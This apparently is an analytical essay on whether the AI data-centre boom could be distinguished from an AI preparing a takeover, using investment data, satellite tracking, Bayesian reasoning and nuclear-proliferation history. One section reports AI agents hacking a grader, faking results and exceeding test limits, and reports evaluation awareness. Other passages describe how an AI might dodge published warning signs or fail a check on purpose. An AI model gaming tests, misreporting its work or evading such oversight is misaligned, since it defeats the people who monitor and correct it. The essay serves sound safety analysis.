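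Other kinds of construction have shrunk while data centres have grown. Over the past year, after adjusting for costs, US spending on factory construction fell by 22 percent, and spending on offices and on warehouses each fell by 13 percent. The main exception was power construction, where spending rose by 6 percent. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent.

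These figures are some evidence against the economic reply, which predicts that people will build the factories too, because they show that an AI boom can last for years without a general boom in industry. But they cover every kind of factory in one country, so chipmakers and robot makers may still be expanding.

A defender of the reply could answer that nobody yet sells a robot good enough to make robot factories very profitable, and that investors would quickly fund the factories if somebody did. The speed of the present boom makes such fast investment believable. Binder's formula for a new automated sector implies that if investors put 2.5 percent of output a year, the share that now goes into data centres, into fully automated industry, that industry would be as large as the rest of the economy in about seven years. This estimate uses the same assumptions as before, including that machines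 can do all of the work.

### Gigawatts, power plants and fabs

Epoch AI (2025) estimated that an AI data centre typically costs $29 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the four companies' spending in 2026 would pay for about 25 gigawatts, which is 4 percent of the average load on the American grid and three quarters of the load on the British one. The true figure must be lower, because Amazon spent about a third of its third-quarter total outside its cloud business and memory chips have become more expensive since the estimate.

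Turning the money into working computers also takes time. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the sites Epoch AI tracks by satellite take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation.

Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, built for Anthropic, is among the furthest along. Epoch AI had expected the first gigawatt data centres in early 2026. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* reports that Epoch AI's count puts New Carlisle first, though SemiAnalysis ranks it fourth. At two kilowatts per chip, one gigawatt can power half a million chips, so two such campuses could house the million chips in the earlier example of an AI running on a stockpile.

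Stargate, OpenAI's building programme, is larger but was much less complete when Epoch AI surveyed it. The survey, *OpenAI Stargate*, counts seven American sites with more than nine gigawatts of planned capacity, about as much as New York City uses at its peak. Only 0.3 gigawatts were running, all at Abilene in Texas. Once finished, the sites could hold the equivalent of 20 million Nvidia H100s, equal to all the AI computing power in the world at the end of 2025.

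Meta owns a fifth of two projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion. According to Fitzgerald, it will start paying rent on the Texas site in 2028 and on the Louisiana site in 2029. So some of what companies are paying for now will open only after the date when several forecasters expect AI to automate AI research.

These giant sites hold less of the world's computing power than their size suggests. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that 13 large American data centres held about 15 percent of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had delivered. Karnofsky hopes that people could stop an AI revolt by shutting down a few places, but they would also have to find the other 85 percent of that computing power.

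Power plants are going up alongside the data centres. At least three of the Stargate sites will generate their own power from gas to avoid the long queue for a grid connection. Customers of all kinds have ordered or reserved 116 gigawatts of turbines from GE Vernova alone. A data centre with its own gas plant doesn't need the grid, but it still depends on the people who run the gas wells and pipelines, so it has only part of the independent power supply that an AI would need.

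TSMC is building most of its new fabs in Taiwan, and demand still exceeds supply. EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Capital Spending Outruns Cash Flow as Intel Faces Supply Limits* (2026) reports that shortages of packaging, memory and other components limited what Intel could ship. According to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), AI companies' demand has raised the price of memory chips and, in turn, of consumer electronics. Ordinary buyers notice the construction partly through these higher prices, which give them no reason to suspect a takeover.

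### The boom compared with what an AI would need

The table takes the requirements for self-sufficient AI one by one.

| Requirement | What companies have added | What people still do | How much of the need this meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 20 million by late 2025, and more since | Design, check and install them | Enough for years of use |
| Power | Gas turbines, on-site plants, long supply contracts | Run and repair the plants, grid and pipelines | Enough capacity, but none of the independence |
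| Fabs and packaging | 13 plants under way in Taiwan, five in Arizona | Install and tune machines, make parts and chemicals | More output from the same human supply chain |
| Mines and materials | More demand for steel, concrete and rare-earth metals | Explore, dig and refine | Hardly any |
| Transport | More freight for existing carriers | Load, drive and deliver | Hardly any |
| Repair | Software that restarts failed computing jobs | Replace broken parts | Hardly any |
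| General-purpose robots | 16,000 humanoids in 2025, mostly for research and marketing | Nearly all skilled manual work | Hardly any |

Repair is the item that still depends most on people, who have to replace every broken cable, pump or power supply. Machines already do some of the work in mines and ports, but people maintain those machines. Companies have therefore made AI far more capable but not much more independent, so θ, in Mohseni's terms, has stayed close to zero.

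But some of the items take longer to supply than others. The boom has supplied chips, which come from the industry that takes longest to build, and an AI with a large stockpile of chips could put off building that industry. An independent power supply and robots that can repair each other are still missing, but both could follow quickly once somebody invents a good enough robot.

The robot industry might not have to build its factories from scratch either, if car makers converted theirs as Todd suggests. The obstacle is still the robot itself, and spending on data centres helps remove it only if Cotra is right that software limits robots more than hardware does.

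### Who decides, and why

People make the decisions in this boom, and they give ordinary business reasons. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2026 that its cloud business could grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. He called the spending a "once in a lifetime opportunity" and said that spreading it over 25 years would be more convenient, but that the world doesn't work that way. Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* results show $677 billion in revenue that business customers have contracted for but Microsoft has yet to earn, 73 percent more than a year earlier, which gives the company enough reason to build without an AI persuading it.

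Meta has a more ambitious aim. Its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in early 2025 that heavy spending was necessary to secure the company's lead in AI, and Meta (2026) quotes him describing the latest quarter as progress towards "personal superintelligence for everyone". In Fitzgerald's count, Amazon and Google did not mention superintelligence when reporting their results. But they are buying much the same equipment as Meta, so an observer couldn't tell from the buildings which company hopes to create a superintelligence and which wants to rent out servers.

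Boards and shareholders can block investment, but some have little power to do so. Meta plans to issue a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027. According to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026), the shares will help pay for investment while preserving the existing voting structure. That structure leaves Zuckerberg in control. Lenders matter more each quarter because the companies increasingly need outside money. But lenders assess whether a borrower can repay them, and a misaligned AI that did profitable work would pass that test.

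Governments have also helped. The American government, for example, helped with TSMC's move to Arizona. Rivalry between America and China makes it harder for either country to restrain its companies. Jassy and Zuckerberg talk to investors about customers and staying ahead, so commercial motives alone might have been enough to start the boom. The rivalry between the two countries would matter more if profits disappointed and the companies wanted to stop investing.

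AI systems have played a modest part in the boom, as assistants. They have sped up some of the chip design at OpenAI and Nvidia, and Furman used an AI coding tool, Claude Code, to help him run the Federal Reserve's model when he studied the boom. Executives sign the contracts and answer to investors for them.

The evidence on motive therefore supports the economic reply. People have spent hundreds of billions of dollars a year on things that a misaligned AI would want, and no AI had to scheme for any of it. We can't yet tell whether people would automate mines, freight and repair in the same way, because the machines to do it aren't for sale.

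### What could end the boom

The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that AI construction will cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, according to Brookings' *The $10 trillion question*. That would average 3.63 percent of American GDP a year, a larger share than the railways, the highways or the telecoms boom took. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies alone will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

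The companies are running short of their own cash. The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash left from operations after capital spending, fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the following year. In the latest quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Alphabet's capital spending equalled 121 percent of the cash from its operations (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). The company covered the gap by selling $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of debt. Investors had good reason to lend because Alphabet was still making large profits, but they might be less willing after a few bad quarters.

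Wachter and Wachter (2026) warn in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest American technology firms could go bankrupt unless expected profits grow in proportion to their investment. Revenue is growing fast so far. *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026) and *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) report strong growth in the companies' cloud businesses.

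Some of that revenue is less secure than it looks because it comes from AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent computing power to run their models and themselves depend on investors. MarketWatch's *U.S. economy is gathering steam. This is the chief reason why* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta hope to raise up to $200 billion between them. If investors lost faith in the AI companies, the cloud companies would lose customers just as their own borrowing became more expensive.

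Shortages are more likely to slow the boom than to end it. Microsoft had forecast more than $50 billion of capital spending for the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion. It also cut its plan for the year by $5 billion because other firms were late in delivering data-centre capacity. A lack of power or local opposition could delay American sites for longer, and some of the construction might then go abroad. Thirty gigawatts would be 5 percent of the average load on the American grid but only 2.5 percent of that on China's.

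The companies have also made commitments that would be expensive to abandon. In the second quarter of 2026, according to 财联社, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft took on nearly $900 billion in new commitments, including leases and contracts for equipment and electricity. By the end of September, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion in future purchases. If a company lost confidence in AI, it would still have to pay for much of this or negotiate its way out, so construction could continue for some time.

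### What would remain after a crash

A crash wouldn't remove what companies had already built. Alphabet expects its servers to last about six years and its data centres between seven and 40. Railway and telecoms investors lost a lot of money in earlier crashes, but the track and fibre stayed in place, and later owners used them cheaply. The same would probably happen to AI chips. At the failure rate that Meta's experience suggests, most of them would still work after five years.

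Computing power would also become cheaper to rent as bankrupt owners sold their data centres to any willing buyer. Lower prices would help an AI with money and a human front man as much as they would help a university or a small company.

A crash in investment would also give people more time because, with less money for research and new factories, capable robots would probably arrive later, as would the mines and repair shops that could run on them. Meanwhile, the existing chips would age and fail. A crash in the next few years would therefore leave a great many chips that still needed people to maintain them, while a crash after companies had built large robot factories would leave the robots as well.

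## Whether commercial construction can be told apart from preparation for takeover

Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres in full public view, but nobody can tell from the buildings whether any AI is misaligned. A large project is easy to find, but working out what its owner or an AI could use it for requires inside knowledge. Nobody has a reliable way to establish what the AI that helped to plan it intends.

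### Finding the construction

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the group tracks data centres with satellite images. Free, low-resolution images show where builders are clearing land, and sharper ones show the equipment. Modern AI data centres produce so much heat that most have cooling equipment outdoors. They also have rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish them from warehouses. When the group's researchers read that Amazon had data centres somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they found them by searching the county for buildings like the ones they had already identified in Indiana.

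The cooling equipment also shows roughly how much electricity the chips use, since nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Where they had another figure to compare with, their estimates were between 77 and 118 percent of it.

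By December 3, 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, though the share could be from 30 to 79 percent. Much of the rest may be in data centres under 100 megawatts, which attract less news coverage. Permits are also harder to find in some countries than in the United States. Satellites can still photograph sites in those countries, and Epoch AI has estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2.

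Outsiders can also check what builders claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and of Colossus in Memphis, and found that the two didn't always match. Commercial images cost from about $15 per square kilometre, so people outside intelligence agencies can make these checks. Outsiders can therefore notice a large new site almost immediately. Conversions of existing factories are harder to spot, because a car plant that switched to making robots might look much the same from above.

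### Working out what a plant is for

Satellite images don't show the chips inside a building or what the chips are computing. Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a data centre, because AI companies rent computing power under secret agreements.

Arms inspectors have a similar problem with plants that can serve both civilian and military purposes. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is now used to make plastics. A factory that produces it could supply a weapons programme but almost certainly doesn't. Inspectors therefore check whether a plant's equipment and records match the use its owner has declared.

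Investigators can uncover a plant's hidden purpose, but slowly. Iraq said its plant at al-Hakam made animal feed, and United Nations inspectors who visited in 1991 couldn't prove otherwise. Some of the best evidence came later from import records. Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of growth medium for bacteria, while its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. In July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents in bulk, but it denied putting them into weapons until the official in charge of its weapons programmes defected that August.

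Acting on weaker evidence is also risky. In August 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum with cruise missiles, largely because American officials believed a soil sample contained an ingredient of nerve gas. The factory made a large share of Sudan's medicines. The American government never produced convincing proof, and the next year it released the owner's frozen assets.

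Inspecting an AI's project would be harder in one respect, because the people involved might not know its purpose. Some people in Iraq knew what al-Hakam was for, so inspectors could question them and one of them could defect. If an AI had a hidden reason for the way it planned a factory, the owner, engineers and suppliers might all believe the business was ordinary, and they could answer every question truthfully without revealing that reason.

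### The odds

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change somebody's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if an AI is preparing a takeover, divided by the probability of seeing it if no AI is. If someone believes there is a 5 percent chance that an AI is preparing a takeover, the odds are 1 to 19. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14 percent.

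| Belief before | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 17% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 51% |
| 20% | 20% | 43% | 83% |

The economic reply is, in effect, that construction by itself is almost no evidence of a hostile AI, because people would build the same things with or without one.

The table also suggests why interpreting the evidence could take so long. Two officials might agree that a document's ratio is 20, but one who started at 1 percent would still think a takeover unlikely, while one who started at 20 percent would want to shut the project down.

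Several weak signs can together be strong evidence. Three signs with a likelihood ratio of 3 each have a combined ratio of 27, enough to raise a probability from 5 to 59 percent. But this holds only if the signs are independent. If an unusually secretive owner explains all three, the second and third add very little.

Even a strong sign would produce many false alarms if hostile projects were rare. Suppose that 1,000 large projects are under way and a misaligned AI is exploiting 10 of them. A sign found in 60 percent of those 10 and 3 percent of the others would be 20 times as common among the exploited projects. Inspectors who visited every project with that sign would still visit about 36 to find six that the AI was exploiting, which would be reason enough to inspect them all but not to bomb any of them on the basis of the sign alone.

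### Suspicious features and innocent explanations

If Lee is right that automating the last few percent of a job rarely pays, a project that did so anyway would look odd, especially if the robots cost more than the wages they saved. But the World Economic Forum's *Why governance is the new infrastructure for physical AI* (2026) notes that demand for production and maintenance in rich countries is rising faster than the supply of workers. A company may therefore automate a job because nobody applies for it. An inspector could check whether the company advertised the job and what pay it offered. The automation would be a strong sign of preparation for takeover only if there were plenty of applicants and the robot was expensive.

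A robot factory with no customers, whose robots all go to build more robot factories, also seems suspicious, but a sensible investor might run it that way for years during a boom, since Binder's fastest-growing economy reinvests everything it makes. It would be stranger if the factory also made its own bearings and solvents at five times the market price, because it would gain little except independence from its suppliers. Governments sometimes pay for that kind of independence too, as the US did when it supported TSMC's fabs in Arizona. Inspectors would have to find out who wanted the factory to make its own supplies and whether the people who approved the plan knew what it cost.

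Independent power generation is almost useless as a sign of preparation for takeover. An AI would need its own power supply to survive without people, but companies such as xAI already generate their own electricity to avoid waiting for a grid connection.

Stockpiles could be stronger evidence of preparation for takeover. If an AI chip can pay for itself within weeks, a company loses a lot of revenue by leaving it in a warehouse. The usual explanation would be a late building or a shortage of power, and an inspector could check both. A twenty-year supply of spare pumps and power units stored beside the chips would be harder to explain as a commercial decision.

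Some control systems prevent people from overriding them, often for good reasons. Protective switches on a power grid have to act within a fraction of a second, and blocking remote commands keeps hackers out. But neither purpose requires removing the manual switch that cuts off a building's electricity. The switch costs very little, so a design without one would be a fairly strong sign of preparation for takeover, though a careless company in a hurry might leave it out too.

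Unexplained designs are weaker evidence of preparation for takeover than they seem. In 2006 NASA flew an antenna designed by an evolutionary algorithm, a program that makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. The antenna looked like a bent paper clip and worked well. As AI designs more factories, ordinary projects will contain more parts that no engineer understands, so finding such parts will become weaker evidence of a takeover attempt. If a single company's AI planned most of the world's factories, there might be no ordinary factories left to compare them with. Engineers could leave a mysterious part out of one machine and see whether the machine worked worse, but testing hundreds of parts this way would take a long time.

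Companies also have ordinary reasons to keep inspectors out, such as trade secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through managed access, which lets owners cover sensitive equipment while inspectors examine the rest. If a company refused even managed access on its AI's advice, inspectors would have better grounds for suspicion.

A capable AI could study any published list of warning signs and avoid them, but doing so would keep it dependent on people for longer. People could still use any manual switches it left in place, and it would still need the last workers if it kept them because replacing them would look odd. The list could therefore be useful even if it never led to a detection.

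### Evidence from the AI itself

The AI's own behaviour could be much stronger evidence of preparation for takeover than anything in a building. AI systems acted outside their instructions several times in 2026, and investigators could sometimes read the reasoning the systems had written down as they worked.

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, METR and the research group Redwood Research examined about 1,300 transcripts. Their findings, which Greenblatt (2026) summarises in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, point to narrow motives. Agents that joined the break-in most often wanted to learn how an automatic program scored their test so that they could trick it. They put great effort into making the cheating look legitimate, and more than 7 percent of the transcripts contained deliberately faked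 results. Yet the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

The investigators could establish a motive because they could compare the agents' raw reasoning with their actions. They published their report within two months of the break-in, though there had been earlier signs. OpenAI says its agents had used unsanctioned message boards during training since May. The case shows that an AI can tamper with its records for a reason unrelated to takeover, so tampering isn't conclusive evidence of a takeover plan. It also shows that investigators can't simply trust the records.

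Such incidents can also stay hidden for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems without permission during tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One case happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search had missed some transcripts. It then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

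Searches on that scale are possible because computers can easily recognise internet addresses. But nobody knows what to search for to find a plan to wait years before taking over. The search also relied on a Claude model to judge the behaviour of other Claude models, which would be a weakness if the reviewer shared their goals.

Most of the behaviour that companies have reported looks more like impatience than a long-term plan. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting a form on a real website when it shouldn't have, and getting around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. The company says these cases had minimal effect. They are evidence that the models don't reliably stay within their instructions, but much weaker evidence about whether any model wants to take over. An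 AI that did want to would have good reason to avoid such minor violations.

### Stated reasons and awareness of testing

An AI's stated reasons may be wrong even when it writes them down freely. In a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the test allowed in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved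 similarly.

If an inspector asked such a model why a factory needed its own solvent plant, the inspector might therefore get a plausible answer that had little to do with the real reason. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation.

Good behaviour in a test is also becoming weaker evidence. Newer models did better in the hacking test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the test. Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 and found signs in 43 percent of transcripts that it had treated an audit as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure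 the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the forum user cheema complains that the company hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Another forum user, peralice (2026), measured such a change in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, using one test where a model could cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in 7 percent when the instructions began with a line saying that the test measured agents' behaviour. The same line had almost no effect on the previous version, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. The result is tentative because it comes from a couple of days' work on a single test.

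Those figures can show how much weaker a test becomes when the model knows about it. Suppose that an honest model never cheats, a dishonest one cheats at Fable 5.2's rates, and an examiner starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to be either. The model then completes ten runs without cheating. A dishonest model that didn't know about the test would do this with probability 0.66^10, or 1.6 percent, so the examiner's belief that the model is dishonest should fall from 50 percent to about 1.5 percent. If a dishonest model would know about the test, the probability is 0.93^10, or 48 percent, and the belief should fall only to about 33 percent. If a dishonest model would never cheat under observation, the belief should stay at 50 percent however many clean runs the examiner saw.

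AISI's testing suggests that this problem is growing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI are weakening, some faster than expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely in the company's models, but lists as a limitation that the models may be aware of being tested more often than the company believes.

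### Limits that need no judgement of intent

Regulators of dangerous industries often set rules that don't depend on intent. Simon Fraser University's *Companion Website*, which accompanies proposals for governing AI, cites the European Union's Seveso III Directive, which automatically imposes duties on any site that holds a certain quantity of a hazardous substance, whatever the operator's record. For chlorine, duties begin at 10 tonnes and become stricter at 25. A similar rule for AI would depend on what the AI and its machines could do.

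The most relevant trigger would be how much of the AI supply chain could run without people. In *Ajeya Cotra on whether it's crazy that every AI company's safety plan is 'use AI to make AI safe'*, Cotra describes AI automating first AI research, then chip design and manufacturing, and finally the whole physical supply chain down to raw materials. As an early indicator, she wants companies to report what share of their software changes are both written and reviewed by AI. She also wants them to publish capability measures at fixed dates, because a company that reports only when it releases a product could leave out its most capable internal systems.

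In factories and mines, regulators could use the test from Planned Obsolescence, which measures how much output would be lost if all the people left. An average across the supply chain would be misleading. If machines could do 99 of 100 essential steps, the chain would be 99 percent automated but would still stop without people to do the remaining one. Regulators would therefore need a list of the steps that still depended on people, and an estimate of how soon machines could take over each one.

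The trigger also has to come early enough for a halt to take effect. Suppose a government wants people to keep at least 1 percent of the work, the human share halves every year, and it takes two years to agree on a halt and enforce it. The trigger then has to come when the human share is still 4 percent, or 16 percent if the share halves every six months.

Keeping people in the supply chain might be fairly cheap at first. If the industry needs 30 million workers, as estimated earlier, 1 percent of the work is equivalent to 300,000 full-time jobs. At $100,000 each, those jobs would cost $30 billion a year, or about 4 percent of what the four largest companies plan to invest in 2026. The industry could grow a hundredfold before 1 percent of its work required 30 million people, if enough people could learn the jobs. After that, the limit would hold back growth, and countries without one would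 have an advantage.

The alarm would go off whether or not the AI was misaligned. If there were a 5 percent chance that it was, 19 out of 20 halts would delay useful factories, and perhaps medicines and cheaper energy, with no demonstrable benefit. Politicians would find these halts hard to defend, especially after the second or third.

Companies could also technically comply with the rule by employing people to press buttons that a machine could press just as well. Regulators could check for this directly by sending everyone home from a plant for a week and seeing whether it keeps running. But AI Impacts thinks an AI would need to rehearse running things without people before it could safely do without them, and the regulator would be ordering that rehearsal. An AI that wanted to avoid reaching the limit could also fail the test on purpose. Regulators could test one plant at a time so that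 the AI never practised running the whole chain, but they might then miss how well the plants worked together.

A limit on computing power would be easier to measure. Keep the Future Human, a website, proposes hard caps on the computation used to train a neural network and on how fast AI systems can run. It argues that governments could enforce these caps without intrusive surveillance of everyone, because so few companies make the chips. The caps could also apply to an AI that tried to take control through software alone, long before it had any factories. But a fixed cap would become less protective as researchers got more out of the same computation, so governments would have to keep lowering it while companies demonstrated how much useful work their AI was doing.

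## What nuclear programmes show about construction that was seen and not stopped

A limit on how independent of people AI may become is useful only if governments enforce it. The history of nuclear weapons is the best-recorded test of whether they would. A bomb programme takes years and needs large plants, and rival governments have often found such programmes early and badly wanted to stop them. China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea all got the bomb anyway, years after outsiders had noticed what they were building.

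### Why a bomb needs a large plant

A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Of every 1,000 atoms in natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235, the kind that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Nearly all the others are uranium-238, which an enrichment plant removes, usually by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. After the plant removes 825 atoms, the 7 make up 4 percent of the remaining 175, a level high enough for power-station fuel. Removing about 167 more raises the share to the 90 percent that a bomb needs. A plant that makes reactor fuel therefore does most of the enrichment needed for bomb material, and the same centrifuges can do the rest.

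Plutonium forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium. Reactors also produce electricity and medical isotopes, and some countries reprocess fuel to reuse it. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that India used a civilian research reactor from Canada for its first nuclear test. France built between 63 and 250 weapons with plutonium from civilian power plants.

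### China

The United States obtained aerial photographs of a Chinese nuclear plant at Lanzhou in September 1959. In December 1960 an intelligence estimate confirmed that China had a nuclear programme and gave 1963 as the most likely date for a first test. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, says the US government understood well that China wanted nuclear weapons.

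Burr and Richelson (2000) report in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test might be the worst event of the 1960s. He mused about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities. His officials drew up plans for air attacks and discussed a commando raid with Taiwan. In April 1963 the military chiefs sent the defence secretary options ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear strikes, but warned that none was guaranteed to work. They thought joint action with the Soviet Union had the best chance. Kennedy's national security adviser raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador that May, but the ambassador was not interested.

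Meanwhile, Robert Johnson of the State Department was arguing that a nuclear China would be less dangerous than people feared, because it would still be far weaker than the United States and a few bombs wouldn't change how either country could fight in Asia. According to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017), he concluded in his study that American policies required "no change". He later added that an attack might miss some facilities, that China could rebuild the rest, and that the political damage would last a long time. Documents in Burr and Richelson's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001) show that by September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by the United States alone. The president also faced an election and wanted to avoid a confrontation. China tested its bomb on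 October 16.

The test surprised American analysts, who had expected China to use plutonium. The bomb used enriched uranium, and the analysts had misjudged China's progress in producing it at Lanzhou. An American attack on only the sites they thought essential to a plutonium bomb could have started a war without preventing the test.

Some officials had begun preparing to live with a Chinese bomb long before then. In September 1962, two years before the test, the State Department approved a publicity campaign to make a future test less alarming to people in Asia, partly through articles that the CIA would place in foreign newspapers.

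### Israel, India and Pakistan

The American government first heard of Israel's secret reactor at Dimona in mid-1960, when an American businessman mentioned it to diplomats in Tel Aviv (Cohen and Burr, 2015). That December, an intelligence committee concluded that the site was for weapons. The same month, Israel's prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, told parliament that Dimona was a research reactor for industry, agriculture, health and science.

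Over the next few years, American officials became less certain of what they had found. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans’ Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) reports that Kennedy insisted on regular visits to Dimona, but the experts who went came away reassured. Israel had hidden the underground plant where it would separate plutonium. Ynetnews' *Declassified documents reveal when US learned Israel was inching toward nuclear bomb* reports that American assessments treated Israel's aim as an open question until the late 1960s. Israel probably assembled its first device shortly before the war of June 1967, and the United States later agreed in secret to tolerate its arsenal. In an article reposted by Progress Pond, Cohen and Burr argue that the project might not have survived if the Americans had discovered it even a year earlier, when it was still fragile.

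India also had a civilian explanation for its nuclear plants. By the mid-1960s it had a reactor that could make plutonium and a plant to separate it, and American officials knew that India could build a bomb. India kept that option open for about ten years, then in May 1974 set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. American intelligence failed to predict it. The plants had taken years to build in plain view, but the decision to use them for a bomb involved few people and left little for outsiders to see.

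Pakistan's programme was much harder to explain away. By 1979 American officials knew that it was building a centrifuge plant at Kahuta, and the United States cut off aid. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help to supply the Afghan resistance, so it resumed aid. In 1984 President Reagan asked Pakistan not to enrich uranium above 5 percent. Pakistan exceeded that limit but kept receiving aid until 1990, by which time it could make a bomb.

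India considered destroying Kahuta in 1982, 1984 and 1986–87, hoping for Israeli help. Fuhrmann cites an account in which Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid, then cancelled it at the last minute. Indian officials feared international condemnation, and an attack could well have started a war with Pakistan.

### North Korea

American satellites spotted a reactor under construction at Yongbyon in the early 1980s. A crisis came a decade later, after inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found irregularities and North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. William Perry, then the American defence secretary, later wrote that his government had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it".

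The United States didn't attack, partly because officials thought the losses in a war would be too high. Seoul, a city of millions, lies within range of North Korean artillery. In 1994 the two countries agreed that North Korea would freeze its plutonium programme in return for two power reactors of a type less suited to producing material for bombs. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the Americans accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. The freeze had held up the plutonium programme for about eight years, so detection gained time, but nobody used that time to end the programme.

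### Programmes that other countries stopped or delayed

Taiwan and South Korea gave up their programmes because they depended on the United States. American officials found out about South Korea's plans in 1974. They threatened to withdraw support for its defence and its civilian reactors, and in early 1976 South Korea cancelled its purchase of a French reprocessing plant. The United States had suspected Taiwan since the 1960s and pressed it into promising to stop in the 1970s, but work continued. In January 1988 a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who had been spying for the CIA fled to the United States with his evidence, and Washington made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor.

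Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American and British intelligence had penetrated the network by about 2000 and intercepted a shipment of parts in October 2003. Libya renounced its programme that December. It was already negotiating to end its isolation, and it had few people who could have made the equipment work.

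Israel used force against Iraq and Syria. In June 1981 it bombed Osiraq, a reactor that France was building near Baghdad, although it was under IAEA safeguards. The attack destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Iraq had only been drifting towards a bomb before the attack and made a determined effort only after it. If so, the attack removed the most visible plant but made the Iraqi government keener to build others.

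In Syria, only about six months passed between discovery and attack. American analysts had noticed an odd building in the desert but couldn't tell what it was until Israel obtained photographs from inside in early 2007. The photographs showed a reactor much like the one at Yongbyon. Israel's prime minister asked President George W. Bush to bomb it. Bush refused because he feared "severe blowback" from an attack without warning or a public justification, and Israel destroyed the building on its own that September.

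### Iran

An Iranian opposition group exposed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002. Over the next two decades, other governments tried sanctions, sabotage and negotiation. Iran limited its enrichment under a 2015 agreement, but the United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran gradually raised its enrichment level to 60 percent. In the example of 1,000 atoms, that leaves about four more to remove to reach weapons grade.

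On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating.

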